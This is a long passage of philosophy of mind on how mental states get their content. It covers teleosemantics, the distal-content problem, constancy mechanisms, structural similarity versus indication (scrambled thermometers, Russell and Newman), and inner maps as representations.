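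Shea's reply makes the result easier to accept, because Swampman lacks thoughts only until he has something to succeed at. It still implies that when he first steps round a tree, he does not see that there is a tree. Shea can say that until Swampman has a record of success, there is no success for content to explain. Those who think he does see the tree need to base content on something he already shares with Davidson. One candidate is the causal links that Fodor's theory relies on, which hold at a single time. Another is structure, since the relations among Swampman's brain states match relations in the world as well as Davidson's do.

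### Copying and likeness

In teleosemantics, one kind of likeness does help to explain function. A frog's signal has its function because it belongs to a lineage in which each generation inherits the signaling mechanism from the one before. Without some likeness between generations, the success of earlier signals could not explain why there are signals of this kind today. But this likeness is between a frog's signal and its ancestors' signals, not between a signal and a fly. Descent also matters more than close resemblance. A badly deformed heart may be very unlike its ancestors' hearts, but it is still a heart and still has the function of pumping.

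The frog's visual system shows how little the signal needs to resemble its object. Lettvin and colleagues denied that the eye sends the brain a copy of the light falling on it, though they did find something like a map, because the fibres end in four layers that each preserve the layout of the retina. In the optic nerve, however, the fibres are so interwoven that a fibre's position is almost unrelated to where in the retina it started. If the endings in the brain were just as jumbled but each still made the frog snap in the right direction, each signal would still have its content on Millikan's theory, as Shea's scrambled bee dances would.

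Functions also explain why a symbol is about a thing and not the reverse, which likeness and information cannot do. A recent restatement of teleosemantics, which uses maps as its example, identifies a symbol's meaning with what some process of optimisation has shaped it to reflect accurately. On this view, a map is about a town because someone adjusted the map to fit the town and not the other way round. For simple signals, "reflect" need only mean that the signal occurs when the condition holds. For a map, it means that distances on paper match distances on the ground, so the map's function is itself to be structurally similar to the town.

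Neander goes further and makes structural similarity part of her full theory of perception. According to Martinez, she holds that a sensory system can acquire the function of responding to a whole range of values, such as colours. It responds with a set of inner states whose similarities and differences mirror those among the colours. This helps with Hume's example of a person who has seen every shade of blue except one. The missing shade has never caused anything in that person, but there is a state whose place among the person's other colour states matches the shade's place among the colours. A history of responses might fix the content of states for shades that the person and their ancestors have often seen, without any mirroring, but similarity helps determine what the state for the missing shade represents.

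## Which link in the causal chain a thought is about

When the spaniel crosses the lawn, the dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on the woman's retina all cause D, yet her thought is about the dog. The distality problem is to explain why. It arises even when nobody makes a mistake. The dog and the retinal pattern cause D together, whereas dogs and foxes cause it on different occasions. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, also separates this problem from the dispute over whether the frog's signal means *fly* or *food*. Everyone in that dispute agrees that the signal is about the thing flying past, and they disagree only about what it represents that thing as being.

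The chain also extends back past the dog. The spaniel may be on the lawn because a neighbour left a gate open, but the woman is not thinking about the gate. A theory therefore has to pick out the dog and exclude both the causes before it and those between it and the thought.

### Why the nearest cause tends to win

Suppose D occurs exactly when a certain condition R holds in the woman's retina, so P(D given R) is 1. On the measure Rupert and Usher favour, R scores log₂(1/0.21) = 2.25 bits, while "dog" scores 2.10. No candidate could score higher than R, since no probability is greater than 1. R also scores higher on mutual information, which is an average, with 0.74 bits to 0.46 for "dog".

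Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories that tie content to the strongest statistical dependence give the wrong contents in neuroscience. A region called the fusiform face area responds strongly to faces, and researchers usually take it to represent them. But its activity will normally depend even more closely on the activity of cells in the thalamus, which visual signals reach earlier. These theories then imply that the face area represents thalamic activity instead of faces. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds may not help. If types of neural activity are natural kinds, thalamic activity remains a candidate for what the face area represents. If they are not, the theory wrongly implies that neuroscientists can't have thoughts about neural activity.

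The problem does not depend on a perfect link between R and D. If a dog can affect D only by way of R, then

P(D given dog) = P(R given dog) × P(D given R) + P(no R given dog) × P(D given no R).

This is an average of two probabilities, and P(D given R) is the higher one, so the dog scores lower than R unless dogs always produce R. Roche and Sober prove this for any chain in which, once we know whether the nearer cause occurred, learning about the more distant one does not change the probability of D. Martinez makes a related point with a theorem called the data-processing inequality. In a simple chain from bug to light to brain cell, the cell's firing carries at least as much information about the light as about the bug.

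Lloyd's measure, P(*x* given D), can score the dog higher than any single retinal pattern. A spaniel seen from the side and a terrier seen from the front produce different patterns, and each pattern may accompany only a few occurrences of D, whereas dogs accompany 86 per cent of them. But Roche and Sober point out that the disjunction of all the patterns may still be more probable given D than the dog is. In this example the disjunction is certain, since D never occurs without one of the patterns. The same measure also gave "dog or fox" a higher score than "dog".

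Fodor's asymmetric dependence has a similar difficulty. If every dog produced the same retinal pattern, D would mean that pattern, because the link from dogs to D would depend on the link from the pattern to D, but not the reverse. Dogs would stop causing D if the pattern did, but the pattern could still cause D if dogs came to look different and stopped causing it. In reality, dogs produce many patterns, as well as sounds and smells, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no link is then basic. Dogs could still cause D if any one pattern stopped doing so, and each pattern could still cause D if dogs no longer produced it. Fodor's conditions would then give D no content.

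Fodor replied that the list of possible stimuli has no end. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, illustrates the reply with the thought that there is a tuba nearby. Almost any stimulation of the senses could cause this thought, including a report in any language the thinker understands. Fodor held that tubas can figure in a law of nature but an open-ended list cannot. As Ryder notes, the reply works only for beliefs, because an inborn perceptual mechanism may respond to a fixed set of patterns. Even for beliefs, the reply rules out only the list as a content, and does not show that each pattern causes D only because dogs do, which Fodor's conditions require.

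### Many patterns and one object

Dretske's answer in 1981 relied on perceptual constancy, the tendency of perception to stay the same while the stimulation of the senses changes. White paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. The woman recognises the spaniel at two metres and at twenty, although its image on her retina is about ten times taller at two metres. Many patterns lead to D, so D does not make it certain that any particular one occurred. But if only dogs produce those patterns, D does make it certain that a dog is there. By Dretske's definition, D then carries the information that a dog is there, but not that a particular pattern occurred.

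Unfortunately, D also makes it certain that one of the patterns on the list occurred. Constancy therefore rules out each individual pattern as what the thought is about, but it doesn't rule out the disjunction of all the patterns.

In 1986 Dretske appealed to learning to rule out the disjunction of stimuli as the content. In Garson's illustration, a kangaroo rat recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to recognise them by smell, so the list of stimuli that trigger its inner state can grow. If the state keeps the same content as the list grows, its content could be the snake but not the list. One could object that the content changes whenever the rat learns a new sign. Garson replies that function determines content, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to one fixed list. The relevant mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli the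 rat comes to associate with the state. But then the content could apparently be "a stimulus the rat has come to associate with this state", and such a stimulus is no further away than the smell. Dretske also conceded that his answer does not help with a creature that has only one way of detecting something, such as the bacterium with its magnets.

### Responding to one thing by responding to another

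Neander accepts that a toad's visual system has the function of responding to light as well as to prey. Natural selection favoured toads that responded to prey, and they did this by responding to light, not the other way round. On Neander's principle, when a perceptual system has the function of responding to one thing by responding to another, its state is about the first. The toad's signal is therefore about the object rather than the light.

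The philosopher Peter Schulte objected in 2018 that this principle can place content too far back in the causal chain. He imagined insects that turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads that have evolved to catch the red ones because they need potassium. These toads respond to potassium by responding to red, so under the principle their signal should mean that potassium is present. But Neander wanted to limit perceptual content to visible features. Martinez notes that Neander applies the principle only to candidates that the rest of her theory has already allowed. This excludes the nutritional value of ordinary prey, because the toad's eyes do not respond to it as such. But in Schulte's example potassium causes the red colour, so it seems to count as something the toads respond to.

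Schulte's own solution combines function with constancy. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes his example of a toad whose cells respond to an elongated object 1 centimetre high, whether its image on the retina is 2 degrees high or 32 (at distances of about 29 and 1.7 centimetres). An object of the right height was present every time this response helped toads to survive, but no single size of image was. Schulte adds that the content must be the least disjunctive of such causes, which excludes the list of images. If several causes remain, it must be the nearest of them, which excludes potassium.

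Garson finds the condition about disjunctions ad hoc and prefers Dretske's appeal to learning. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's criticisms fail. The condition does need some support beyond giving the desired answer, but Lloyd needed a similar restriction, so Schulte's account is not alone in needing one.

Balthazar's objection would apply even if the condition had that support. Suppose two surfaces fill someone's view. Surface A reflects all the light that falls on it, and B reflects half. The person's visual system has a simple constancy mechanism, which makes whatever sends the most light to the eye look white.

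| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | What looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

When the even lighting dims, the light from A falls by half but A still looks white, which is an example of constancy. Something at the eye also stays the same, because the light from A is still the brightest in view. This is a single relation rather than a long list of patterns, and in the uneven lighting the experience follows it and not the actual colour of the surface. The nearer cause is therefore still a candidate for what the experience is about.

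Schulte could reply that the whiteness of a surface is a more natural property than being the brightest region in view. Balthazar answers that surface colour is just as complicated. How a surface reflects light often depends on relations between the energy levels of its electrons, and very different physical structures can reflect light in the same way. Real visual systems use far more cues than this mechanism does, but they too have only what reaches the eye. Some property at the eye, perhaps a complex one, therefore probably accompanies their outputs as closely as the distant property does.

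Structural similarity does not settle which link a thought is about either. A toad might have a series of inner states whose order matches the heights of objects rather than the heights of their images. But its brain must work out an object's height from the size of the image and some cue to distance. Ordering objects by that combination gives the same result as ordering them by height, so the toad's inner states match both equally well.

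### What the user needs

Millikan's theory ties a signal's content to what its user needs. The frog's tongue needs food, whatever pattern the food makes on the retina, and it comes back empty if the pattern occurs without food. Similarly, D leads the woman to open the door and call, which works only if there is a dog to come. The neighbour's gate is irrelevant, because a dog that had dug its way under the fence would come too.

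Millikan's approach can also pick out a nearby cause as the content when that seems right. For example, an inner state that makes the pupil narrow protects the retina only if too much light is reaching the eye. If that state represents anything, it represents the light at the eye, not the lamp it came from.

Millikan's answer does not rely on any likeness between signal and object, and it handles both ends of the chain better than the other answers do. But it also allows a state to be about things the creature cannot detect, such as the predators that the kimu avoid without ever seeing them. Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding functions to statistical theories so that they pick out a cause at the right distance. However, they say that if a state depends most closely on a nearby cause while its function and content concern a distant one, it is unclear what information contributes to the explanation.

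### Seeing, and chains of the wrong kind

Philosophers face similar questions about seeing. In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), Grice argued that a person sees an object only if the object helps cause her experience. He imagined someone who seems to see a pillar straight ahead. A pillar is there, but a mirror hides it and reflects a similar pillar that stands elsewhere. The person sees the reflected pillar because it causes the experience, although the hidden pillar fits the experience equally well.

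The sun and the retina also help to cause the experience, but the person does not see them. Grice answered that the object seen must cause the experience in the kind of way that a hand does when someone looks at it in good light. He left the details to specialists. As with Cummins's example of caloric, his answer identifies the right kind of link without explaining what makes it the right kind.

An object can cause an accurate experience without being perceived. Suppose the spaniel knocks over a ladder, which hits the woman on the head. The blow makes her hallucinate, and by chance she seems to see a spaniel beside a fallen ladder. The spaniel caused her experience, and the experience is accurate, but she does not see the spaniel. Philosophers call this kind of route from object to experience a deviant causal chain.

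Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, requires the experience to match the scene before the eyes. He also requires that a range of alternative scenes would have produced different experiences, each matching its own scene. The woman's hallucination fails this test because, if a terrier had knocked over the ladder, the same blow would still have made her seem to see a spaniel.

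One of Lewis's cases separates dependence from the causal process itself. A spaniel is in front of a man whose eye is working normally. Light from the spaniel reaches his retina, the usual signals reach his brain, and he has an experience that matches the scene. But a censor is standing by to make sure that he would have exactly the same experience whatever the scene was. The censor does nothing in this case, but if there had been a terrier or an empty lawn instead, the censor would have stepped in and the man would still have seemed to see a spaniel. His experience therefore does not depend on the scene, and Lewis concludes that he does not see it.

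This verdict is hard to accept, because the idle censor changes nothing that actually happens between the spaniel and the man's brain. *Censored Vision*, a discussion of the case, treats the censor as outside interference with a mechanism. One could then say that the man does see, because his visual mechanism would produce the right dependence without the censor.

Lewis counts an experience as matching a scene if the experience's content is true of the scene, so his matching condition is not a version of the old resemblance theory, though it may sound like one. If the woman's experience represents a brown dog on a green lawn, it matches any scene with a brown dog on a green lawn. Nothing in her brain has to be brown or green, or laid out like a dog on a lawn. Another person's experience could have the same content with a different pattern of neural firing, and it would match the same scenes.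 The condition therefore presupposes that the experience has content. That is not a defect in a theory of seeing, but a naturalist cannot use the condition to explain what gives an experience its content.

Lewis also allows that someone might see even if her experiences don't match the scene in front of her, as long as the mismatch is systematic and she knows how to work out the scene from them. An example might be someone who has learned to correct for prism glasses that flip the image.

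A naturalist could still borrow the dependence requirement, which does not presuppose content. But the woman's experience depends on her retinal image as well as on the lawn, and a change in the image can alter her experience even if the lawn stays the same. Lewis does not have to choose between the image and the lawn, because he is explaining what it is to see the scene before the eyes, whereas a theory of content has to explain why the experience is about that scene.

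## Whether reliable causation already amounts to similarity

All the causal accounts discussed so far rely on inner states depending in some way on outer conditions. A defender of similarity may reply that this dependence is already a kind of likeness. If warmer air always bends a thermostat's metal strip further, the amounts of bending correspond to the temperatures, so on this view a theory that starts from causes also starts from structural similarity. The strength of this reply depends on how much two sets of things must match to count as structurally similar.

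### When two structures match

Suppose A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, but the other two pairs have never met. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, observes that one can map such a group by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of people who know each other, which here gives four dots in a ring. The dots and lines don't resemble people or acquaintance, but the two systems have the same structure. Two sets have the same structure with respect to a pair of relations if one can pair their members one to one, so that members of the first set stand in the first relation exactly when their partners stand in the second. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism.

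A homomorphism is looser, because it can match several items to the same one. Kitchen scales that show whole grams give 70.2 and 70.4 grams the same reading, but they never give the heavier of two things the lower reading. The readings preserve the order of the weights but not the fine differences.

Structure can also consist of operations that lead from one item to another. Shea uses the example of a music class in which parents and children sit in a circle. Let I take each child to that child's parent, let f take each child to the next child on the left, and let g take each parent to the next parent on the left. If the parents sit in the same order as the children, then stepping left and going to the parent leads to the same adult as going to the parent and stepping left:

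I(f(x)) = g(I(x))

If the parents sit in a different order, the equation fails for this g. But some other operation on the parents always satisfies it. Starting from any parent y, go to that parent's child, step left to the next child, and then go to that child's parent. With I⁻¹ for the way back from parent to child, this is

g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))), or g = I∘f∘I⁻¹

Substituting I(x) for y gives the first equation, so the match cannot fail. The recipe works for any operation f and any one-to-one pairing, even one that assigns children to adults at random. Then g might send an adult to someone on the far side of the room, and the only reason to mention g would be that it completes the match.

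It is therefore trivial that *some* operation on the parents matches the children's step to the left, but not that the parents' own step to the left does so. Shea captures this difference by distinguishing natural relations, such as position or rotation, from relations that one can specify only by listing the pairs.

If each of several outer conditions reliably produces its own inner state, the states and the conditions are isomorphic under some pair of operations. If several conditions produce the same state, there is still a homomorphism, since any relation among the states can be carried back to the conditions that produce them. So reliable causation entails structural similarity, but only of a kind that any pairing guarantees. It doesn't follow that a natural relation among the states matches a natural relation among the conditions, or that such a match helps to explain what the states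 are about.

### Two thermometers and a smoke alarm

Two hypothetical thermometers each register five temperatures. In the first, the column is higher when the air is warmer. The second contains a peculiar liquid, so the temperature still determines the column's height, but warmer air does not always make it higher.

| Temperature | Height of ordinary column | Height of scrambled column |
|---|---|---|
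| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

The scrambled thermometer is as reliable as the ordinary one. In both, each height occurs at only one temperature, so the probability of that temperature given the height is 1. If the five temperatures are equally likely, the height of either column carries log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about the temperature. But the warmer of two temperatures always produces the higher column in the ordinary thermometer, and does so for only four of the ten pairs in the scrambled one.

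Suppose a thermometer's column reliably moves through the heights 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 as the temperature rises one degree at a time. We can still match a rise of one degree, f, with a change in the column, g, which takes it from 3 to 5, from 5 to 1, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 2. This kind of similarity comes automatically with the reliable causal link. A match between *warmer* and *higher* is a similarity between natural relations, and a causal link can be perfectly reliable without it.

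Stampe's and Dretske's accounts treat the ordinary and scrambled thermometers alike, because neither account uses the match between the order of the heights and the order of the temperatures to explain content. On both accounts, a height of 5 in the scrambled column represents a temperature of 2 degrees. In the ordinary thermometer, the matching order is a by-product of its causes.

Order still has practical value. Misreading the ordinary column by one unit gives an error of one degree, while the same mistake with the scrambled column gives an error of two, three or four degrees. At 2.5 degrees the ordinary column would presumably settle between 2 and 3, but the table does not show what the scrambled column would do. These are good reasons for engineers to build orderly instruments, and perhaps for evolution to favour orderly brains. But they concern how well someone can use readings that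 already represent temperatures, so they do not show that the order makes the readings represent anything.

A smoke alarm has only two states, sounding and silent, which go with smoke and no smoke. More smoke goes with more noise, so here too there is a structural similarity. But the alarm's states can't be scrambled as a thermometer's can. They can only be swapped, so that the alarm sounds when there is no smoke and is silent when there is, and then more smoke goes with less noise. With two states, an order is either preserved or reversed, so the match holds however the alarm works. The same is true of D if we count its absence as a second state, with D for a dog and no D for no dog. D then has a structural similarity to the presence of dogs, but any reliable link would have given it that similarity.

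### What O'Brien's thermostat leaves out

O'Brien used two imagined cases to argue that the thermostat works by resemblance. In the first, the strip's bend matches the temperature without the air causing it, and the furnace still works. In the second, the air heats the strip without changing its shape, and the furnace doesn't work.

In *Structural and indicator representations*, Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) reply that Dretske's theory was never about causation as such. In O'Brien's first case, the bend still makes the temperature certain, so indication can still explain why the furnace works. O'Brien foresaw this reply and set it aside, arguing that Dretske has a causal theory only if indication is a causal relation. Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that Dretske would have offered a causal theory if he had wanted one.

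Their reply needs a qualification, because Dretske also required the probabilities to reflect laws. If some third thing kept the bend matched to the temperature, the bend would indicate the temperature even though the air did not act on it, and O'Brien's case would not distinguish indication from resemblance. But if the two matched by luck, the furnace would work just as well even though the bend indicated nothing, so O'Brien is right that the furnace needs only the match.

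His second case removes more than the orderly match between bends and temperatures. A strip that keeps its shape also gives the switch no difference in shape to respond to. The case therefore shows that the strip must take different shapes at temperatures that require different furnace settings, but not that the shapes must come in any order.

A strip scrambled like the second thermometer can test whether the order of the shapes matters, and Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski described one in 2017. At 33 degrees, the strip's shape is closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34. If each shape still switches the furnace on or off as the temperature requires, the room stays just as comfortable. Such a thermostat would be awkward to build, because a simple contact at one point would no longer be enough, but it would work without depending on any natural similarity between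 shapes and temperatures.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think similarity does explain success in other devices, such as maps, where the scrambling would do harm. They speak of success because similarity can explain mere movement no better than indication can. Nirshberg and Shapiro imagine gluing the strip to something rigid, so that its shape no longer changes with the temperature. The shape would still control the furnace, though often at the wrong times. Likewise, if an experimenter stimulated a frog's cell directly, the cell would still trigger the tongue, but the tongue would catch nothing. The link to the world, whether one calls it indication or resemblance, affects whether the furnace heats a cold room and whether the frog eats.

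### Whether an indicator is a very coarse map

William Ramsey argued in 2007 that detectors, such as brain cells that fire when an edge is in view, are mere triggers, and that inner models with the same structure as their objects are much better candidates for representations. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, denies this division. To measure something, a device must have states whose relations match relations among the quantities it measures. Certain neurons in fruit flies meet this condition because their activity varies with the temperature. A car's oil light also meets it, although it has only two states and a fuel gauge has many.

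Morgan then compares two definitions of representation. The psychologist Randy Gallistel requires a homomorphism between a representation and its object, causes that maintain this match, and a role in guiding behaviour towards the object. Dretske requires an indicator that has come to control behaviour because of what it indicates. If every indicator is homomorphic with what it indicates, whatever meets one definition also meets the other.

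Plants and animals have internal clocks that daylight keeps in step with the day, and both definitions cover them. Neither covers the clock of a Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived in the dark for millions of years. This clock has a period of 47 hours and helps to regulate the fish's metabolism, but there is nothing outside the fish that it both responds to and guides behaviour towards. Morgan concludes that detectors "just are structural representations", although he adds that this does not make them mental.

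Nirshberg and Shapiro reach a similar conclusion with a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for each whole gram, so it has the same length for every weight from 1 gram up to 2. The second stretches only for every 2 grams, the third for every 4, and so on, up to a spring that does not move until the weight reaches 100 kilograms. The first spring is structurally similar to the weights, and no step seems large enough to end the similarity. But the last spring is a switch, like any simple indicator. They infer that indicators and structural representations differ in degree, not in kind.

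This is right about what causation entails, since the recipe for g guarantees it, but the series does not show that similarity explains what any of the springs represents. If someone scrambled even the first spring, so that its lengths no longer rose with the weights, and repainted the dial to match, a grocer could still weigh potatoes with it. The last spring has only two states, so its similarity to the weights, like the smoke alarm's, would remain under any rearrangement.

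Nirshberg and Shapiro respond to the case of the scrambled thermostat by saying that a resemblance may be there but hard to see without the right key. They describe sixteen brain cells in a four-by-four sheet, where only the middle four are active and form a square. If the same cells lay in a single row, or in no order, the square would no longer be visible. But a process that treated the right cells as neighbours would still find it.

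The answer covers two different situations. If other processes in the brain work out shapes from which cells count as neighbours, then those processes use a relation among the cells, even if an anatomist cannot see it. The scrambled thermostat contains no such process. Each shape of the strip sets the furnace by itself, and the only key is the one an observer can construct with the recipe, starting from the temperature that goes with each shape. Because that key is built from the pairings of shapes with temperatures, it cannot explain them.

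Nirshberg and Shapiro come close to accepting this when they discuss vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes, so one could rank the three calls to match, but no monkey uses the ranking. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree that the calls do not form a structural representation together, and maintain only that each call is one by itself. The remaining similarity is that the presence or absence of a call matches the presence or absence of an eagle, just as a smoke alarm's sounding or silence matches the presence or absence of smoke.

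Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, suggests that the two sides have different kinds of use in mind. A system can use a set of states, or it can also use the relations among them. Detectors easily qualify as structural representations if using the states is enough, but many do not if the system must also use the relations. To tell the two apart, Artiga disturbs the match between the relations among the states and the relations among their conditions, while leaving each state tied to its own condition, and asks whether the system does its job less well.

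Take a cell in a cricket's ear that fires at fifty times its resting rate when a bat's ultrasound arrives. If an injection raised this to a hundred times but the cell still fired on the same occasions, the cricket would escape from bats as often as before. How the firing rates compare with one another doesn't matter for a light-sensitive cell in the eye either, although that cell has many states. One could explain how it helps its owner by listing its firing rates, the brightness that goes with each, and the effects of each further on, without comparing the rates. Artiga notes that one could change how the rates compare at will, provided that each brightness still had its own rate.

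Artiga extends this to the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. One hypothesis is that the layout saves energy, because cells that need strong connections lie close together. If that is its only benefit, moving some of the cells without changing their connections would leave vision as good as before. The layout would then have a natural similarity to the scene, as a map does to its territory, but would not represent anything. A traveller, by contrast, uses the layout of a road map when she reads the distances between towns off the distances between dots.

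Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish detectors from maps by their flexibility. Detectors, they say, only react to what is there, whereas a map can guide someone who is planning a journey at home. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, thinks that this underestimates detectors. Cells that respond to edges help a person to see a table, and she may then put a coffee cup on it or push it against the door to keep out intruders. So a detector need not be tied to any one response. Rupert's point that detectors can contribute to flexible behaviour is fair, but it does not restore a role for similarity, because the cells could contribute in the same way if their firing rates were scrambled.

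### Millikan's mapping rules

Ruth Millikan treats isomorphism as more basic than Stampe did. She writes that a theory based on function explains only how representations can be false, and must rest on some further account of what representing is. Her own account appeals to mapping rules. Bee dances map onto the locations of nectar, and this mapping is supposed to help explain why the bees that follow the dances find the nectar. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that isomorphisms are much too common to serve as the basic relation.

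Shea thinks this objection does not apply to Millikan's theory, because in that theory past success fixes what the dances mean and the isomorphism is only a result. The dances also signal direction, and the bees succeeded because nectar was often at the same angle from the direction of the sun as the dance was from the vertical. The rule that pairs dances with places is an isomorphism, but so is the rule produced by any other theory that gives each dance its own content.

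Even Shea's scrambled dances pass Millikan's test. In these dances, one to five waggles correspond to 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 metres respectively. Adding a waggle corresponds to an operation that takes 75 metres to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150 and 150 to 100. So this list of distances preserves structure too, and Millikan accepts that mapping rules can be as bizarre as we like. But if every possible list passes, the test cannot help us choose between them.

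Real signals are seldom scrambled, perhaps for simple reasons. Shea mentions a suggestion that bees returning from further away have less energy left and so waggle less. If so, the order is again a by-product, because a single physical process like this tends to produce an orderly series, while a scrambled series would need a separate arrangement for each distance.

Millikan also uses mapping rules to explain how a signal that has never been used before can have a meaning, and here the order does matter. Suppose that, by chance, no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees to the vertical. Such a dance would still mean that there was nectar at 84 degrees from the sun, although no past success depended on it. Similarly, in Shea's orderly list the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, so six waggles would mean 50 metres. The scrambled list stops at five waggles and assigns no distance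 to six.

Shea explains this by the bees' mechanism rather than by a prior isomorphism. If a single mechanism converts any angle of dance into a direction of flight, then natural selection has favoured its general way of working, which extends to angles that have never come up. A defender of similarity could fairly answer that the mechanism sends bees the right way at a new angle only because rotating the dance matches rotating the direction of flight. This match between natural relations seems to belong to the explanation of what the new dance means, though it is not needed for dances with a history of success. The case resembles Hume's missing shade of blue, where a state's place among other states helped to settle what it represented.

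### Russell's inference from experience to the world

Other causal theories start from experience and address what we can learn from it about its causes. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1927), in *The Analysis of Matter*, called his version the causal theory of perception. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, describe it as a variety of Locke's view that we know outer things through inner representations of them. Locke thought an idea of a shape resembles the shape, whereas Russell claimed only that experiences and their causes share a structure.

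Russell assumed that different experiences have different causes, so if someone hears two notes at once, two different stimuli have reached the ear. Notes also form a series from low to high, so he inferred that their stimuli form a series ordered by some property that corresponds to pitch. We cannot tell from hearing what that property is in itself. Newman compares this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. The man could learn how the parts are arranged, but not what the colours are like.

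The scrambled thermometer shows that such an inference may establish very little. Suppose someone can see the column but has no other access to the temperature. Different heights have different causes, as Russell's principle requires. The heights form a series from 1 to 5, so she infers that their causes form a series with respect to some character. She is right, but the temperatures in that series come in the order 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, so she cannot work out from her conclusion which days are warmer.

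Newman's objection generalises this. Russell had written that where we infer from perceptions, "it is only structure that we can validly infer". Newman took him to mean that there is some relation under which the world has a certain structure, and that we know nothing else about the relation. But any collection with enough members has such a relation. For example, four people who have never met, A, B, C and D, form a ring under the relation that holds between A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, and between no other pairs. Saying that *some* relation arranges them in a ring therefore tells us only that there are four of them. *Is Structure Not Enough* draws out the awkward consequence that, on Russell's view, observation can discover only the number of things in the world, because the rest follows by logic.

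One could exclude relations that exist only as lists of pairs. Newman thought that this defence would end in a distinction between important and trivial relations, which is much harder to justify. The better remedy is to say which relation one means. The claim that the four people form a ring *by acquaintance* is informative, and in this case false. Newman considered whether Russell could name causal continuity as the relation that gives the world its structure. But if Russell knew anything about the nature of that relation, he would know more than structure, and he had said that we do not.

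Russell wrote to Newman about Newman's objection on 24 April 1928, in a letter that readers have generally taken as a concession. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (2017), Landini argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text, and that restoring it changes our understanding of how Russell saw the challenge. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to every version of the causal theory of perception.

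A causal theory of content does not have Russell's original problem, because it is not limited to structure. A causal theorist can say that dogs cause D, which names both the things and the relation. The objection is more serious for a theory on which structure alone determines what thoughts are about. If the woman's brain states only had to match the world under some relation or other, they would match any collection with the right number of members. To explain why they are about the animals in her neighbourhood, a defender of the structural theory would have to specify which relations count or add a connection between her and those animals, most obviously causation.

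## Inner maps and models that represent by their structure

One way to specify which relations count is to ask what a structure does for the system that contains it. Philosophers often imagine a toy car steered by a card with a groove in it. As the car rolls forward, a pin moves along the groove and turns the wheels. The car has no sensors, but if the groove bends where the street bends, the car reaches the far end. If the groove is too straight, the car hits the kerb. The car succeeds only to the extent that the groove matches the shape of the street, whereas a scrambled thermostat can still keep a room comfortable. Modern defenders of resemblance think some brain states guide behaviour as the groove does, and that the structure of these states helps determine what they represent.

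### Depiction and target

Cummins criticised causal theories in 1989 and proposed a replacement in his 1996 book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*. On his theory, a structure depicts whatever shares that structure, regardless of what caused it or how anyone uses it, so the groove depicts every street with the same series of bends. Each time the system uses the structure, it applies it to one thing, which Cummins calls its target. An error is a mismatch between what the structure depicts and its target. If someone loads the card for Elm Street and sets the car down in Oak Street, the groove still depicts a street shaped like Elm Street, but its target is Oak Street, and the car crashes.

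This gives Cummins a simple answer to the disjunction problem. If causes don't help determine what a structure depicts, mistakes can't change what it depicts, however often the system makes them.

However, a structure depicts too many things. The groove also depicts any other river with the same bends, and an accurate inner model of the spaniel would depict its littermate equally well. Cummins uses targets to determine which of these things a thought is about, and he explains targets in terms of function. A chess program, for instance, may have a component whose job is to represent the current position. That position is the target of whatever the component produces, even if the component gets it wrong. So on this theory, similarity explains what the woman takes the dog to be like, but function has to explain which dog she is thinking about.

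Even so, Cummins uses similarity to explain more than most of its defenders do. Others who believe in single, map-like inner representations use structure to explain why a state is a representation at all, and many of them look elsewhere to explain what it represents. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, finds Cummins the only clear exception in this group.

In a 2004 paper, O'Brien and Jon Opie also base content on structure, but they restrict the relations that count. The relations among the vehicles must be physical, such as distance or strength of connection, which excludes relations that someone has made up just to complete a match. The relations among the things represented can be of any kind, so distances between marks on a chart could match differences in price. A single relation among the vehicles must also correspond to a single relation in the world throughout.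 Facchin, who uses a version of their definition in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, imagines a map that shows some distances by the spacing of its dots and others by how dark the dots are. Such a map would fail the definition and would be very hard to use.

### Exploiting a correspondence

Physical relations are still easy to find, so this restriction leaves too many matches. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out that it makes no sense to ask whether two things are isomorphic until someone has specified the structure in question. The whole numbers and the fractions match in quantity, since one can pair them off with none left over. They don't match in order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, but no whole number between 2 and 3. A printed map has a key that shows which marks count, but a brain has no key, so something else has to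 determine which of its relations count.

Shea answers that a structural match counts only if the system exploits it, which means that the system's own processes respond to the internal relations involved and that the match explains the system's success. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, treats these as separate requirements, which he calls causal sensitivity and success relevance. Shea illustrates a failure of causal sensitivity with the colour of neurons. Some neurons might be slightly pinker than others in a pattern that matches something in the world, but no process in the brain responds to these differences in colour. In Williams's example of a failure of success relevance, the distances between a frog's patterns of brain activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy.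 Even if the frog's brain responds to those differences in activity, the match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

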